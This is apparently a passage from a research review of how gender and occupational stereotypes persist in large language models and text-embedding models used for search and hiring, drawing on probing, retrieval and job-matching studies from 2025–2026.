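Reasoning nearly eliminated the career association in Claude and greatly reduced it in the GPT comparison. This counts against the idea that every aligned model keeps hidden stereotypes. The Llama result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the model was prompted to think step by step but also to include no additional text, so it could not write the steps down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so these scores don't describe their current ones.

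Apsel and Jones then tried words without social content. "Cause" and "restore" have neutral definitions, but "cause" tends to occur near unpleasant words and "restore" near pleasant ones. Models reproduced these associations, and reasoning did not reduce them. Apsel and Jones suggest that the models may still contain both the social and the non-social associations, and that reasoning changes the answer only where alignment has trained them to avoid a stereotype. Tests of outputs alone can't confirm this.

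### Gender inside current models

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained classifiers, called probes, on the internal vectors of recent open models to predict whether a model would choose a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one or "unknown". The probes worked well in most layers and failed only in some of the earliest. Reasoning generally made prediction harder in Qwen-7B and QwQ but easier in Qwen-32B, so it doesn't reliably remove the information the probes use. These probes predict the model's answer, though, whereas the 2019 classifier predicted the gender lean of a word.

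*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) more directly links gender in a model's internal representations to its decisions, a link missing from the 2019 experiments. Llama-3.1-8B predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The more masculine its internal representation of a first name, the more often it identified pastors correctly and the less often it identified dietitians correctly. The paper notes some inconsistencies.

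Other studies complicate the idea of a hidden bias that matches the old stereotypes:

- *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested models on pictures of people whose gender is impossible to see. For most occupations the models defaulted to "male", even where their internal vectors leaned female. The paper cites Gonen and Goldberg and argues that alignment masks bias without removing it. But here the answers are more male than the vectors, so the vectors hide something different from what the 2019 paper found.
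- *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that a language model before alignment assumed a higher share of women than US employment figures show in nearly all of 84 occupations. A general male default would predict the opposite.
- *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that alignment can increase implicit racial bias by weakening a model's internal representation of race, which makes it harder for the model to detect that a stereotype is involved. The paper leaves gender to future work.

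The last result matters for debiasing in general because if a model needs a representation of gender to recognize a stereotype, making gender unrecoverable could make its answers worse. Bai and colleagues likewise do not recommend aiming for a model with no associations.

### Text-embedding models for search and hiring

Search engines and hiring programs often use text-embedding models, which turn a whole text, such as a résumé or a job advertisement, into one vector. The program then recommends the texts with the nearest vectors, so a text's neighbours directly affect people.

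Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) ran the closest recent match to the 2019 classifier test in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. They used 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles, balanced by gender, and trained a neural network to predict each applicant's gender from a biography's vector and structured details such as education and experience. Across nine embedding models, accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.5% on the original biographies. It fell to between 74.5% and 80.2% after they removed names, pronouns and titles, compared with 50% for guessing.

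OpenAI's larger embedding model had the highest accuracy after this removal, at 80.2%, but averaged GloVe vectors reached 75.7%. Most of the remaining cues are evidently in the words themselves, and a newer model makes them only slightly easier to detect. This supports Gonen and Goldberg's résumé argument insofar as gender can still be recovered, but it does not test whether neutral words with similar stereotypes still lie close together.

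García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, did compare neighbours, but without labelling them male or female. They searched for jobs similar to a masculine title and to its feminine form, in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and compared the two ranked lists with a score called rank-biased overlap (RBO):

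$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{o_1}{1} + \frac{o_2}{2} + \dots + \frac{o_n}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the lists and $o_d$ is the number of titles that appear in the top $d$ of both, so the score is the overlap averaged over every depth. Identical lists score 1. By this formula, a long list and its reverse would score about 0.31, and two random orders would average 0.5. The paper instead gives 0.5 as the score for a list and its reverse.

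Five embedding models scored between 0.89 and 0.95. These scores can hide differences among the top 20 results, because the lists contain thousands of titles and the top 20 positions make up less than 1% of the average. The researchers therefore also looked at the Spanish title with the lowest score in one model. Two of the top 20 results for "abogado", a male lawyer, contained a word like "associate" or "assistant", while eight of the top 20 for "abogada", a female lawyer, contained a word for a junior position such as "assistant" or "intern". A job seeker would notice this difference, although it is the worst case for that model.

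The organizers of a 2026 competition for job-matching systems used the same score. In *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026*, Gasco et al. (2026) report about 0.78 for their baseline when only names and gendered job titles changed. They warn that a high score shows that rankings are stable under these particular changes, not that a system is fair in general.

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, gave five search models pairs of documents that differed in gendered words. They then swapped internal values between each model's runs on the two documents to find which components changed the relevance score. In four of the models, a small set of components in the later layers accounted for most of the effect. These components also help match words in the query with words in the document, so altering them to remove gender could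 make search results worse.

### Why few researchers count neighbours now

No published study appears to have run Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour count on a current text-embedding model or large language model. One reason is that outside researchers can't inspect the internal vectors of models like GPT-4. Another is that text-embedding models are typically used to compare longer texts rather than single words. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited six embedding models for hiring and rejected WEAT because its short word lists are a poor substitute for résumés and job descriptions. The same objection applies to counting the neighbours of single words.

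Yadav instead measured the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each profession, treating a higher value as a sign of less bias. Training one model to imitate another model's outputs lowered this value from 0.776 to about 0.60, which looks like a large increase in bias. But the difference was unstable, and sometimes reversed, when Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the strongest principal components. The score also falls whenever a model spreads all biographies further apart, because it doesn't compare men with other men or women with other women. A neighbour count would avoid this problem because it uses only the order of the cosines, not their size.

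The count is still possible in principle. A text-embedding model returns one fixed vector for the word "nurse" on its own, so one could build a vocabulary of single words, take the labels from an older embedding or from word counts in text, and find the neighbours as before. Large language models also begin by looking up a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word in a table, which anyone can read if the model is open. But counting neighbours in that table would measure only the vectors the model starts with, because every later layer changes them according to the sentence.
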